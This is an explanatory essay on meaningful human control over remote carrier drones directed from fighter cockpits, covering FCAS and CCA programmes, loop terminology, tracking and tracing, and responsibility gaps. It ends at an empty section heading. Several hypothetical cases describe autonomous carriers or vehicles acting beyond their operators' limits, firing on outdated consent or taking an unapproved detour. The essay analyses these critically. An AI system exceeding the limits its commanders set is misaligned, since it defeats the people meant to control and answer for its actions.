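# Meaningful human control over remote carrier drones directed by a fighter pilot, and how the requirements for it are specified

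## Crewed fighters and the remote carriers they direct

A remote carrier is an uncrewed aircraft that carries sensors, jammers or weapons. The pilot of a crewed fighter, called the command fighter, assigns it tasks, and onboard software controls how it flies to carry them out. The name comes from the Future Combat Air System (FCAS), a joint programme of France, Germany and Spain. The U.S. Air Force calls its equivalents collaborative combat aircraft (CCA).

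Many governments, and the engineers who worked on FCAS, have said that such aircraft must stay under meaningful human control. Roughly, this means that people, not only machines, decide on the use of force, and that they know enough about the decision, and have enough time and power to intervene, to be responsible for it. How hard this is depends a good deal on how the pilot communicates with the aircraft and how much the software does between orders.

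### What remote carriers are for

Airbus's *Crewed and uncrewed in seamless collaboration* describes remote carriers by their payload. Some would fly ahead as remote sensors and send back what they detect. Others would carry out attacks with missiles and bombs, or electronic attacks that jam or deceive the enemy's radars and radios. The payload is modular, so planners can choose it to suit the mission.

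Remote carriers vary widely in size. MBDA, the European missile maker that led the remote-carrier work in FCAS, had several families in mind, somewhere between drone, missile and interceptor, according to Boursorama's *"Un succès" : MBDA évoque l'héritage des travaux du Scaf*. The U740 Valkyrie, which Airbus and the American firm Kratos hope to sell to Germany, is a jet with a take-off weight of about three tonnes, an internal weapons bay and an advertised range of more than 5,000 km, according to Xataka's *Mientras España y Francia buscan su caza del futuro* (2026).

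Air forces want remote carriers because an uncrewed aircraft can take the most dangerous part of a mission, such as the approach to an air-defence battery, while the pilot stays further back. Several of them also give one fighter more sensors and missiles than it could carry itself. In a joint vision signed at the Paris Air Show in June 2023, the air chiefs of the three FCAS nations wrote that remote carriers would also "create unpredictability and confuse the enemy", as Osborne reported in *European FCAS Chiefs Agree To Collaborative Air Combat Vision*.

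The argument from numbers holds only while the aircraft stay cheap, and there is little public evidence about their price. Col. Timothy Helfrich, who manages U.S. Air Force fighter purchases, told reporters that the price of the first American models is classified but is at or below a target of one third of the price of an F-35. Air & Space Forces Magazine, in *Air Force Selects Both General Atomics and Anduril for CCA Production*, puts that at roughly less than $30 million each. This is cheap for a combat jet, but still expensive enough that a commander would hesitate to sacrifice one.

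### The link and the software on board

In the 2023 vision, the pilot of the command fighter takes charge of parts of the air battle and directs the uncrewed aircraft in it. Orders and sensor data travel over what FCAS planners call the combat cloud, a data network shared by crewed aircraft, remote carriers and other forces. The air chiefs wanted it to be mesh-like, redundant and built from different kinds of network. In a mesh, every aircraft can relay messages for the others, so an order has several possible paths to its recipient. Airbus has flown such a mesh in Finland, where a compact airborne data link connected two fighter jets, a helicopter and five remote carriers on one mission.

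Older fighters need extra equipment before they can direct remote carriers. Airbus and the Israeli company Rafael are working to let the Eurofighter direct the U740 through new connections in its Litening 5 pod, an externally carried sensor container, and small changes to the fighter's avionics.

A mesh makes a remote carrier less likely to lose contact, but cannot rule it out. A carrier that flies low behind a ridge or into heavy jamming may have no neighbour in range to relay messages. Engineers call it lost link when the carrier and the pilot cannot exchange messages. The carrier must then rely on its earlier orders and its software.

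That software has two layers. Flight autonomy keeps the aircraft safe by holding height and speed, avoiding the ground and other traffic, and bringing the aircraft home. Mission autonomy works out how to carry out a task. If the order is to search an area, it plans the route, points the sensors, and divides the ground between two aircraft if two are available. Test crews tend to work on the layers in that order. At Eglin Air Force Base in Florida, where a squadron uses two XQ-58 drones as stand-ins for remote carriers, early flights dealt with basic navigation and safety checks. Aerospace America's *Air Force pushes Collaborative Combat Aircraft from concept to combat readiness* reports that later flights practiced intercepting a single opponent beyond visual range, using software that ranged from hand-written rules to deep reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and reward.

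The U.S. Air Force buys aircraft from some companies and mission autonomy from others. It owns the technical standard, the Autonomy Government Reference Architecture, that lets one company's software run on another's aircraft. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force validates open architecture, expands Collaborative Combat Aircraft ecosystem* records the first trials, which used RTX Collins software on the General Atomics aircraft and Shield AI software on Anduril's. The Air Force wants quick updates and competition between suppliers. Flight autonomy mostly matters to control when it fails, whereas mission autonomy interprets every order the pilot gives, so replacing the mission autonomy overnight can also change how a familiar aircraft responds to a familiar order.

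### The European programme and its end

Paris and Berlin launched FCAS in July 2017, and Spain joined in 2019. They planned a "system of systems", with a new crewed fighter at the centre and remote carriers and the combat cloud around it. MBDA led the remote-carrier part, pillar 3, with Airbus and the Spanish company Indra as partners. Julien writes in *The Death of FCAS*, a newsletter essay sharply critical of Berlin and Airbus, that about 3.4 billion euros was committed over two research phases without producing an airworthy demonstrator. That can only be true of the fighter, because Airbus had launched a remote-carrier demonstrator in flight from an A400M transport in 2022.

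In June 2026 the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, and the French president, Emmanuel Macron, gave up the joint fighter (Rinke, 2026, *Germany and France drop joint fighter jet project*, Reuters, 8 June). Sprenger (2026, *German, Spanish FCAS companies rally to preserve breakthrough fighter tech*) traces the failure to years of quarrels between Airbus and the French manufacturer Dassault Aviation over leadership and intellectual property. Nobody seems to have blamed the remote carriers or the network.

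Merz said in July that France and Germany would continue developing the cloud "in a different format", Fakti.bg reported. The remote carriers have a good deal of support, but their future is less certain. Stéphane Reb, the president of MBDA France, said on 11 June that the remote carrier pillar, his own company's project, had counted as a success and that there would be follow-up work. He also warned that MBDA would move the roughly one hundred people working on it to other projects if nothing happened within six months to a year, that is, by some point between December 2026 and June 2027. The existing FCAS contracts end in 2026.

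Germany also wants to buy a remote carrier, which officials call the *Jagdbomberdrohne*, or fighter-bomber drone. The quickest option was a direct purchase of Boeing's MQ-28 Ghost Bat, which the Australian air force already flies. In October 2026 Berlin dropped that plan in favour of a wider competition. In *Germany Drops Boeing MQ-28 Ghost Bat Rapid Procurement Plan*, Newdick (2026) expects the competition to run into the next decade. Fakti.bg's *Germany changes course for its new unmanned fighter* reports that trials of the rival aircraft are due to start in 2027 and that entry into service has slipped from 2029 to the early 2030s. The Ghost Bat and the U740 can both compete. The U740 made its first European flight on 29 September 2026 and changed its mission in the air, but Airbus has yet to integrate its own mission system, MARS, into the aircraft.

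Germany has also yet to choose a new crewed fighter. dpa (2026) reported that the defence minister, Boris Pistorius, expects a decision by the end of March 2027. He named two options, which are joining the Global Combat Air Programme (GCAP) of Britain, Italy and Japan, or a project led by Airbus with other European partners that would deliver in the early 2040s. On 30 November Merz and the Italian prime minister, Giorgia Meloni, agreed that their defence ministers would sound out industry about German entry into GCAP, according to Yeni Şafak (2026). GCAP's aircraft should enter service from 2035. Either way, Germany will probably have remote carriers before it has a fighter designed to command them. The first German pilots to direct them would then fly Eurofighters and F-35s, whose cockpits were designed before pilots had this task.

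### The American programme

The U.S. Air Force is further along. On 17 June 2026 it announced production contracts for two aircraft, the FQ-42 from General Atomics and the FQ-44 from Anduril, which had flown as prototypes under the names YFQ-42A and YFQ-44A. The announcement, *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts*, also lists six companies that may supply mission autonomy software. The Air Force is funding three of them (Anduril, RTX Collins Aerospace and Shield AI) for a first six-month contest and plans to choose a main supplier by summer 2027. The full licence fee depends on whether the software gives operators what they need in practice.

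The Air Force should receive at least 150 aircraft under the first contracts by the end of the decade. ExecutiveGov reported a later plan for 500 combat-ready aircraft by 2032. If deliveries stood at 150 in 2030, meeting that target would require some 350 more in about two years, and therefore much larger orders soon. The Air Force eventually wants about 1,000. This older figure dates from 2023, when, according to the Congressional Research Service, an official assumed two remote carriers for each of about 500 advanced fighters. That ratio was a planning assumption and does not establish how many aircraft a pilot can supervise.

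Testing has gone quickly despite one serious setback. In April 2026 a YFQ-42A crashed in California shortly after take-off, and test flights of that model stopped for about six weeks until a software fix was ready. Anduril's YFQ-44A fired its first missile in July, and General Atomics' YFQ-42A followed in November. According to Airforce Technology's *YFQ-42 CCA launches AIM-120 from internal bay*, both were due to join the Emerald Flag exercise in December. The YFQ-44A carries weapons only under its wings, while the YFQ-42A can also carry them in an internal bay. Rogoway (2026), in *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile*, considers the bay an advantage because it keeps the radar signature small. In October an F-22 pilot directed a YFQ-44A from the cockpit in flight.

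### The steps of an attack

Air forces commonly divide an attack into six steps, together called the engagement cycle: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess.

A lone pilot in a command fighter directs four remote carriers, twice as many as American plans assume for each fighter. Two carry sensors, one carries a jammer and one carries two missiles. The pilot has orders to find and strike a truck-mounted air-defence radar, which guides missiles against aircraft. The radar is somewhere in a 20 km by 20 km area that contains a village. After the pilot consents to the strike, the link to the armed carrier drops for 90 seconds.

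| Step | What happens | In the invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Find | Sensors detect something that may be a target | A sensor carrier picks up radar signals from inside the box |
| Fix | Sensors, software or people establish what it is and where | The second sensor carrier takes a bearing from another angle; the two bearings cross at a truck |
| Track | Sensors keep the position up to date | The truck drives off and both carriers follow it |
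| **Target** (critical) | Someone or something selects it for attack, and settles the weapon and the moment | The pilot checks the truck's distance from the village, chooses the armed carrier and consents |
| **Engage** (critical) | The attacker releases the weapon | The armed carrier flies to its launch point while the jammer blinds the radar, and fires |
| Assess | Sensors and people establish what the weapon did | A sensor carrier looks at the wreck and at the ground around it |

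The two steps in bold contain the critical functions, selecting a target and attacking it. Debates about human control concentrate on them because this is where force begins. The earlier steps affect the selection more than the table shows. If the software has sorted forty vehicles in the box and put three on the pilot's display as possible radars, the pilot selects from those three, and may select a fuel lorry that the software has mislabelled. The last step can also lead back to the critical ones, because the armed carrier has a second missile and a report that the radar has survived is a reason to fire it.

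### In, on and out of the loop

People often describe control over such a machine by the human's position relative to its "loop". With a human in the loop, the machine acts only after a person consents. With a human on the loop, the machine acts by itself while a person watches and can veto its actions. With a human out of the loop, the machine acts by itself and nobody can intervene in time.

The labels are useful, but they describe single functions better than whole aircraft. The armed carrier in the example avoids the ground without human involvement, which is uncontroversial. It may also choose its route while the pilot watches, and wait for the pilot's consent before it fires. Calling the whole aircraft "human in the loop" describes only how it fires.

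The labels also do not settle how much a person decides by consenting. In *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program*, its account of the July shot, the U.S. Air Force promises that "CCA will not autonomously employ weapons" and that only a human operator will decide to release one. In the same text Gen. Dale White, who oversees the programme, welcomes evidence that the aircraft can "execute the weapon employment sequence autonomously within pilot-defined parameters". The two statements can both be true if a person decides on the shot and the machine then carries out the steps that lead to it. How much the person decides depends on how wide the parameters are. If the pilot approves a strike on a particular truck, at a particular position, for the next half minute, the pilot has selected the target. If the pilot approves strikes on any air-defence radar in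 a given area for the next hour, software will select the target, perhaps long after the pilot has turned to something else. The Air Force could describe either arrangement as a human decision to release a weapon. The test cannot show which of them will apply in service, and because the aircraft fired at a digital target, it did not test whether a pilot can tell a radar truck from a lorry.

The pilot's time and knowledge also matter, but the definition of "in the loop" does not account for either. It covers a pilot who is dodging a missile and has three seconds and a red symbol to go on, as well as one who has studied the tactical picture for two minutes and knows where a nearby village is.

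The label can also change in flight without anyone choosing it. A veto depends on a working link, so a human on the loop is out of it as soon as the link fails. Consent given earlier still holds after a failure, because the aircraft already has it, but it becomes outdated as the situation changes. In 90 seconds a truck at 40 km/h covers a kilometre, which may take it from an empty field to the first houses of the village. A carrier at Mach 0.8, the speed the U740 reached on its September flight, covers more than 20 km in the same time, the full width of the box. The sensor carriers are still in contact, so the pilot may watch the truck turn towards the village and be unable to tell the one aircraft that has the missiles. That aircraft could fire on the consent it holds, circle until the link comes back, or turn for home, and somebody has to decide which before it takes off.

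## What "meaningful human control" means

When the armed carrier in the radar example loses contact, it has only the consent its pilot gave earlier, which becomes more outdated as time passes. The pilot is still considered "in the loop". Campaigners wanted a phrase that would distinguish such cases from real decisions, and since 2013 the usual one has been "meaningful human control".

### The origin of the phrase

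In March 2013 Lord Astor, a British defence minister, promised the House of Lords that weapon systems would "always be under human control". A British doctrine note from 2011 had been less definite. It described an unmanned aircraft that searches an area for a particular type of target and reports what it finds to a supervisor, who may then authorise an attack. The note called it "only a small technical step" from there to an aircraft that fires based on its own sensor data, and said this would be legal provided the controlling system could apply the law of war properly.

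Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013), a policy paper from a British campaign group, argued that Britain's promise of human control was inconsistent with its doctrine. A person would set some limits on even a fully autonomous weapon's mission, so "human control" alone ruled out very little. The group wanted Britain to commit to meaningful human control over individual attacks. UNIDIR's *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014), from the United Nations' disarmament research institute, credits the group with coining the term.

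Article 36 named three requirements: information, action and accountability. The operator and the planners need adequate information about the target area, why something has been identified as a target, the mission's aims, and the weapon's immediate and longer-term effects there. A human operator must start the attack with a positive action. The people who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome.

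For the radar truck, this means the pilot knows where the village is, why the software picked out this vehicle and what the missile would do to nearby houses. The pilot must also do something to start the attack, so an arrangement that only lets the pilot veto it would not be enough.

The words "over individual attacks" matter too. Article 36 accepts that one attack may include several target objects, but not that a weapon may go on to further attacks that each need a new assessment of the target and its surroundings. A pilot who consents to strikes on any air-defence radar in the box for the next hour has therefore consented to too much, because the second radar may stand beside a school. UNIDIR noted as early as 2014 that people were omitting these words, which left it unclear whether they wanted control over weapon systems, critical functions or attacks. The distinction matters because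 a pilot can direct a remote carrier wherever they want and still have poor control over the attack it carries out.

### Three components drawn from existing weapons

*Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (Horowitz and Scharre, 2015), a paper for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, starts with weapons already in service. Horowitz and Scharre were partly answering a stricter proposal from the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a campaigning body, which had told a United Nations meeting in 2014 that a commander must have "full contextual and situational awareness" of the target area and a means of stopping the attack quickly. They replied that commanders have lacked full awareness since at least the catapult, and that nobody can recall a stone once it has left the sling. They argued that a definition that rules out such old weapons cannot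 identify what is new about autonomy.

After looking at how soldiers, pilots and ships' crews use weapons today, they arrived at three components:

1. Human operators make informed, conscious decisions about the use of weapons.
2. They have enough information to ensure that their action is lawful, given what they know about the target, the weapon and the context.
3. Designers and testers have prepared the weapon, and instructors have trained its operators, so that people can control its use effectively.

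A pilot who has compared the truck's position with the map and then consented has made an informed, conscious decision. Whether the pilot has enough information depends on where the truck will be when the missile arrives, which the 90-second break makes uncertain. The third component must be met long before the flight. Test crews must have found out what the armed carrier does when a consent is old, and the pilot must have practised with the carrier.

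Horowitz and Scharre's components allow people to share the work, so not everyone involved needs the whole picture. If one person chooses the target and another releases the weapon, each is responsible for their own part. Horowitz and Scharre also count at least 30 countries with defensive systems that shoot at incoming missiles, rockets or aircraft without a person approving each shot. People control these systems by setting the rules, deciding when to switch them on, and watching them, ready to switch them off. Article 36's demand for a positive action fits such systems only if switching one on counts as starting the attack.

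A definition based on accepted practice can hardly be used to criticize that practice. It does sensibly avoid outlawing the homing missile by accident. But navies accepted automatic guns against missiles over open sea, where there is little else to hit, and that acceptance does not justify automatic attacks on trucks near a village.

### Tracking and tracing

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven wanted an account of meaningful human control that engineers could design for. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), they based it on John Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility. In that theory, people are responsible for an action when the mechanism behind their decision responds to reasons and is their own. A person with a severe fear of open spaces may see every reason to help someone lying in the street and still be unable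 to go out. That person is excused because the mechanism fails to respond to reasons. Someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin has no such excuse, because they chose to rely on the coin. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend the idea from a person's mind to the whole arrangement of people, software and machines through which the person acts, and derive two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

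Tracking is the condition that the system responds, demonstrably and verifiably, to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances, however many layers of hardware and software lie between the person and the effect. It has a factual half, which they borrow from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Suppose P is the statement "there are civilians beside the truck". The system tracks P if two things hold:

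- If P were true, the system would report P.
- If P were false, the system would not report P.

The other half is that the system would change what it does if the facts gave the people in charge a reason to act differently, or if their reasons changed.

The word "would" excludes right answers that come from luck. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of an image classifier that separated wolves from huskies very well, but did so by relying on the snow in the background of the wolf pictures. A carrier's software could make the same kind of mistake if all its training pictures of radar trucks showed them parked on gravel. It would do well in tests on gravel, but miss a radar on a village street and label a fuel lorry on gravel as a radar. No system meets the condition perfectly, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that somebody has to set a reasonable threshold of reliability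 for each purpose.

If the truck drives in among the houses during the 90 seconds and the carrier fires anyway, the carrier has stopped tracking the pilot's reasons, since the pilot now has a strong reason not to fire and the carrier's behaviour has not changed. If the carrier has a camera that can recognise houses and it holds fire, it responds to that reason directly. If it circles whenever it loses the link, it responds more crudely, but in a way the pilot would probably endorse.

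Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require only that the reasons belong to some relevant human, who may be a designer, a legislator or a commander rather than the pilot. A carrier that refuses the pilot's order because the rules of engagement forbid firing that close to houses may therefore be under meaningful human control. A weapon may also be under such control when a commander knows that it cannot tell soldiers from civilians and deliberately uses it for an unlawful attack. The weapon does what the commander wants and the commander is guilty, so control in this sense does not guarantee good conduct. Control can also depend on the surroundings. In their example, planners keep a self-driving car that copes badly with cyclists under control by giving it a separate lane. A commander could likewise keep a carrier with a poor classifier away from villages.

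Tracing concerns the people. Among those who design, program, deploy or operate the system, at least one must understand, or be in a position to understand, both of the following:

- what the system can do, and what effects its use may have;
- that others may legitimately blame or otherwise morally judge them for those effects, because of the role they hold.

The name "tracing" comes from how philosophers treat drunk driving. A drunk driver may be incapable of responsible action at the moment of the crash, so they trace responsibility back to the decision to drink before driving.

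One person must have both kinds of understanding. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine programmers who know exactly what the machine's limits are but think the military is responsible for its use. The commanders know they are responsible for its use but overestimate the machine because they have had too little training with it. Although everyone means well and the group has all the necessary knowledge, no one in it satisfies the condition.

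### Piloting, the loop and command

None of these accounts requires the pilot to fly the remote carriers by hand. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that a person may be in control from a distance in space and time, through technology that carries out their decision. Flying by hand is also not enough for meaningful control, because a crew that steers an aircraft perfectly but sees only a small patch of ground through its camera may not know who lives in the building it is about to hit.

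They argue that being in the loop is not enough, because a person there may influence some part of the process but not a more important part, may be too overloaded to respond properly, or may misunderstand what the system can do.

*Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) distinguishes between direct and indirect control. Direct control depends on how far the machine relies on a person, for example whether an operator can override it. Indirect control depends on how far people can trust the machine's performance because others have designed and tested it well. A pilot directing four carriers will have a good deal of indirect control and will need to save direct control for the most important decisions.

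More radically, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) propose in *Meaningful Human Command* to replace the word "control" with "command", a term they credit to Kate Devitt's 2023 work. Devitt proposed a kind of advance directive, like the instructions a patient leaves for doctors, that limits what an autonomous weapon may do in various situations. Hepworth and colleagues build instead on mission command, a practice in many Western armies where commanders tell subordinates what to achieve, why, and within what limits, and leave them to work out how. A machine would receive the commander's intent in a form it can process, then act on its own initiative within that intent.

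They have practical arguments for this. Continuous supervision needs a continuous link, which an enemy will try to jam. Waiting for a person loses the speed that the military wanted from autonomy. Armies already assign responsibility through command, so a commander who delegates to a machine would remain answerable in a familiar way.

These arguments are strong against the supervisory control that Hepworth and colleagues describe, in which an operator has direct oversight and can intervene. They are much weaker against the accounts above. Horowitz and Scharre accept weapons that nobody can recall, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept decisions that people make long before their effect. Both accounts allow for a pilot who gives a carrier a task with limits.

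The analogy is also imperfect because mission command among people relies partly on the subordinate being answerable too. A lieutenant who misreads the colonel's intent and shells a village can face a court martial. Hepworth and colleagues concede that mutual trust does not carry over to machines and expect commanders to have confidence in them instead. They would also give robots the equivalent of a rank to show what each is suited to do. But a rank cannot make a carrier answerable, so the commander's own understanding has to cover what the lieutenant's judgment would have covered. "Command" describes well how a pilot will work with remote carriers most of the time, but for the critical functions it still has to be backed by something like tracking and tracing.

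### Three cases

A pilot might approve every proposed target by reflex, and critics have used this kind of case since the debate began. Article 36 (2015), in a briefing for members of parliament, demanded more than a person pressing a button on a computer's instruction. Horowitz and Scharre describe someone in a room who fires a weapon by pressing a button whenever a bulb lights up, with no idea what the button does. The American delegation to United Nations talks, which preferred the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", similarly argued that an operator may control every aspect of a weapon and still exercise little judgment over its use (quoted in Firlej and Taeihagh).

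The pilot therefore fails the test of informed, conscious decision. The system as a whole could still satisfy tracking and tracing if the software identifies targets very reliably within limits that a well-informed commander has chosen. It could then respond to that commander's reasons, and its acts could be traced back to that commander. The pilot's button press would add only a false impression of who decides, and an air force would be wrong to rely on it as a safeguard. How often pilots slip into this habit is an empirical question, and the answer depends heavily on workload.

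Horowitz and Scharre count a pilot who fires a homing missile at an aircraft beyond visual range as having meaningful control, even though the pilot may see the target only as a symbol and a computer steers the missile after launch. Their reason is that the pilot combines the sensor data with other knowledge of the situation and knows from training how the missile behaves. The missile itself responds to very few reasons; for example, it will not turn away to avoid a bus. The pilot makes up for this by checking for a bus before launch, which works only if little can change before impact. During a 30-second flight, a truck at 40 km/h moves about 330 metres, but if a weapon searches for an hour, the same truck can drive 40 kilometres. A homing missile and an armed carrier that looks for its own targets are technically similar, with no clear line between them, but the pilot's knowledge can become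 much more outdated while the carrier searches.

In the last case, an armed carrier does the right thing unexpectedly. The pilot has consented to the strike and the link has dropped. The pilot expects the carrier to fire, but it breaks off its run. When the link returns, the pilot learns that the carrier had detected houses near the truck. UNIDIR lists predictability among the things that shape control, and warns that even a predictable action may have surprising results in a particular environment. In this case the action itself was unexpected, although the pilot would have wanted the result.

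This carrier may well be under control according to the tracking condition, provided that it broke off in response to the houses. If glare on the lens had caused it to break off, the good result would be luck. The tracing condition also requires somebody to have understood that the carrier could do this. The pilot's surprise suggests a gap in training, which is a mild failing under Horowitz and Scharre's third component.

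The surprise would have been more serious if it had involved firing. Hepworth and colleagues describe a fictional uncrewed ground vehicle carrying a wounded soldier to hospital. Its commander has told it to report back with a recommendation before accepting any detour that would add more than 5 per cent to the journey. A fallen tree forces a 7 per cent detour, the vehicle's message does not get through, and it takes the detour anyway. The commander approves afterwards. Hepworth and colleagues treat this as disciplined initiative, which seems reasonable for an ambulance. The same reasoning would not excuse an armed carrier that exceeded its limits to hit a radar, even if it hit the right target, because the limits were among the commander's reasons and approval afterwards cannot undo a death.

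### The responsibility gap

Much of the pressure for meaningful human control comes from the worry that autonomous weapons will kill people wrongly and leave nobody responsible. Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, defines responsibility gaps as situations in which no moral agent is responsible. The philosopher Robert Sparrow gave the best-known argument for such a gap in his 2007 article *Killer Robots*. He was writing about weapons that choose their own targets in ways their makers cannot fully predict. His argument follows, with an objection to each premise.

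1. *To fight justly, we must be able to hold someone responsible for the deaths we cause.* One may object that wars already include deaths for which nobody is to blame, such as those from a well-made shell with a faulty fuse. A defender of Sparrow can answer that a faulty fuse is a breakdown, whereas an autonomous weapon may choose the wrong target while working as its makers intended.
2. *The designers are not responsible.* They may have warned the buyer about the weapon's limits, and the more autonomous it is, the less they can foresee what it will do. But a designer who can foresee that there will be mistakes, without knowing which, may still be reckless in selling the weapon, and a warning in an appendix does not always discharge the duty.
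3. *The commander is not responsible.* The commander's orders do not determine which targets the weapon picks. Against this, a commander who sends out a weapon knowing it to be unpredictable resembles the person who tosses the coin, and must answer for having relied on it.
4. *The machine is not responsible.* Sparrow argues that we cannot punish something that cannot suffer. Some philosophers deny that responsibility depends on punishment, although this helps little in practice, because hardly anyone wants to put a drone on trial.
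5. *There is nobody else.* States and companies are missing from the list, and courts can make them pay. Payment may help a victim's family, but it does not show that any person was in a position to prevent the death.

If all five are true, using such weapons is wrong. Most of the dispute is about the commander. Hepworth and colleagues say that a chain of human decisions always leads to the deployment of a weapon, so a chain of responsibility is always present. Those decisions surely exist, but they do not guarantee responsibility, as Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's example of well-meaning programmers and commanders shows. Each person in the chain may have made a decision without anyone understanding the combined effect.

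Something close to this happened in the 2003 Iraq war, when American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed those on board. Horowitz and Scharre cite the incident as an example of the "accountability gap", in which a malfunctioning weapon chooses the target and perhaps no human is responsible for the error.

For remote carriers, Sparrow's argument is strongest when software selects the target under a broad consent. It is much weaker when the pilot consents to a strike on one truck that both sensor carriers have located. Even then, a similar problem can arise earlier if the software has labelled a fuel truck as a radar and nobody in the chain knew how often it makes that mistake.

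### Who answers for the shot

In practice an inquiry may well find someone to blame, but it may be the wrong person. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called this the moral crumple zone. The nearest human takes the blame for a failure they could hardly control, which protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. One of her cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected. Much of the public account focused more on the pilots' mistakes than on how automation had shaped their skills and the situation they suddenly had to handle.

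A pilot who directs remote carriers could easily become the next example. Suppose the pilot consents to a strike on the fuel lorry. Investigators will find a record of the consent, with the time and the pilot's name, but the wrong label may have come from training pictures that a contractor chose two years earlier. Court-martialling the pilot would satisfy Article 36's demand for accountability if that demand were applied without its demand for information. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven object that holding people responsible when they lacked the relevant control may be unfair and hard to enforce in court.

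Tracing tells investigators to look for somebody who understood both the machine and their own role. There are four obvious candidates.

| Person | Decides, in the radar example | May fail to understand |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot | Which truck to strike, and when | How the software sorted the forty vehicles and how often it errs |
| Mission commander | The box, the time allowed and the number of carriers | What the sensors can distinguish on that day and in that terrain |
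| Commander who set the rules of engagement | How close to houses a carrier may fire, and what it may do after a lost link | How this model of carrier behaves, if the rules cover many models |
| Designer | How the software labels vehicles and treats an old consent | That others may blame the designer for a strike |

While the link works, the pilot is the natural person to hold responsible. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven add that operators should check, before they depend on a system, that it will let them do what they ought to do. A pilot who takes off without finding out what the carriers do after a lost link may be responsible for the result, even though the pilot can no longer change it by then. But pilots have to rely on engineers, inspectors and mechanics for most of what they know. If those people have left something out, the responsibility moves back to them. Designers must also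 make it reasonably easy for operators to check.

One of the two commanders is more likely to satisfy the condition for a shot during the 90 seconds, because the shot carries out a decision that one of them made or allowed in advance. Peter Asaro, an academic critic of autonomous weapons, would not accept this, because he requires a human decision close in time to each attack. Roorda thinks that commanders who follow NATO's targeting procedures properly can keep a weapon under control with no operator at the moment of attack. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree that this is possible in principle but doubt that today's commanders know enough. They cite the former war-crimes prosecutor Dan Saxon, who listed what a general would have to consider before using such a weapon. A general fighting a war may not have time for the whole list, which includes the weapon's accuracy, its ability to comply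 with the law in that particular place, the means of switching it off, the enemy's chances of tampering with its software, and the training of its operators.

The designer usually has the opposite problem, knowing the technology well but feeling little responsibility for a particular strike. Whether tracing holds depends a good deal on whether the designer's knowledge reaches the people who do take responsibility. In the case of the fuel lorry, quite possibly none of the four satisfies tracing. That would change if the designers measured how often the software confuses lorries with radars and told the mission commander in terms a non-engineer can use, and the commander accepted the risk.

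The tracing condition requires at least one person who is "in the position to understand", so an air force might claim that one well-briefed general at headquarters satisfies it for thousands of flights. To be useful, the condition has to apply to each kind of decision separately, so that, for example, someone who understood the rule for lost links is responsible for that rule.

### Too vague to use

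A common complaint is that the phrase is too vague to guide people who build systems. Horowitz and Scharre feared that without a clear definition it would become an "empty platitude" and only shift the argument to what "meaningful" means. UNIDIR called "meaningful" inherently subjective. Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, observe that even supporters of the requirement have not settled what it contains. When CNAS (2015) presented the three components to governments, it took no position on whether the concept was useful or whether states should adopt it.

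The usual reply is that law often works with undefined terms. UNIDIR points out that states have banned weapons that cause "unnecessary suffering" without defining it. An undefined standard can vary with context, and it needs to, because a soldier entering a room has a fraction of a second to decide while a planner choosing a fixed target may have days. A single number for both would be absurd. For this reason, Horowitz and Scharre prefer Article 36's "adequate" information to "full" awareness, and their own components of meaningful human control are similarly flexible.

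Letting context determine what "meaningful human control" means works for diplomats, but it works less well for an engineer who must decide how many seconds a consent remains valid. Software can take context into account only if somebody has specified which features matter. Cook's *Taming Killer Robots* suggests judging a weapon by time, geography and discernment. Time and geography translate readily into limits for a carrier, such as half a minute or a set distance from a village. Discernment is harder because somebody must decide how reliably the software has to tell a radar from a lorry. A treaty can leave the phrase vague, but somebody with the authority to do so must define it for each type of aircraft and mission.

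### Control spread over people and machines

A deeper objection is that nobody has the sort of control that the phrase assumes. An article in the German journal Ethik und Militär, which draws on feminist studies of science and technology, argues that neither people nor machines are autonomous by themselves, and that what they can do emerges from a combination of operators, interfaces, training data, software updates and habits, all of which change one another.

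The article applies this to FCAS. A demonstrator of its decision support shows the operator a vehicle and gives an 83 per cent probability that it is a particular Russian air-defence system. The operator can click for more information. Checking everything would use up most of the time that automation was meant to save, but operators who don't check have to trust the software. With many vehicles in view, the software would have to select which to show, so somebody has to set a probability threshold. A low threshold puts false targets on the display, and a high one leaves out real targets. The article concludes that it seems inappropriate to hold operators fully responsible for the resulting errors, and that real control over such systems does not appear feasible, even for a military willing to give up speed.

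The description of the assembly is convincing, but the conclusion goes further than it needs to. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also treat people, machines and institutions as one system, and ask whether it responds to human reasons and whether somebody in it understands enough. A person can still make a decision that many things influence; otherwise courts could never convict anyone who worked for a large organisation. The dilemma about speed is also less strict than it sounds, because the pilot in the radar example can let the software search, plot routes and follow the truck at full speed, and spend the time saved on checking one vehicle before one shot. This would no longer work with thirty vehicles to check in four minutes.

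The threshold is a harder problem, because a pilot cannot check a vehicle that the display does not show. Whoever sets the threshold helps to select the target, perhaps years in advance and without thinking of it as a decision about the use of force. If the pilot and the mission commander do not know where the threshold is set, they have less control over the selection than either believes.

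## What law and national policy demand

Whether an air force breaks a rule by hiding its probability threshold from its pilots depends on which rules apply to it. These range from treaties between states to one general's written promise. Compliance with the most widely binding rules tends to be the hardest for an engineer to test.

### The law of armed conflict

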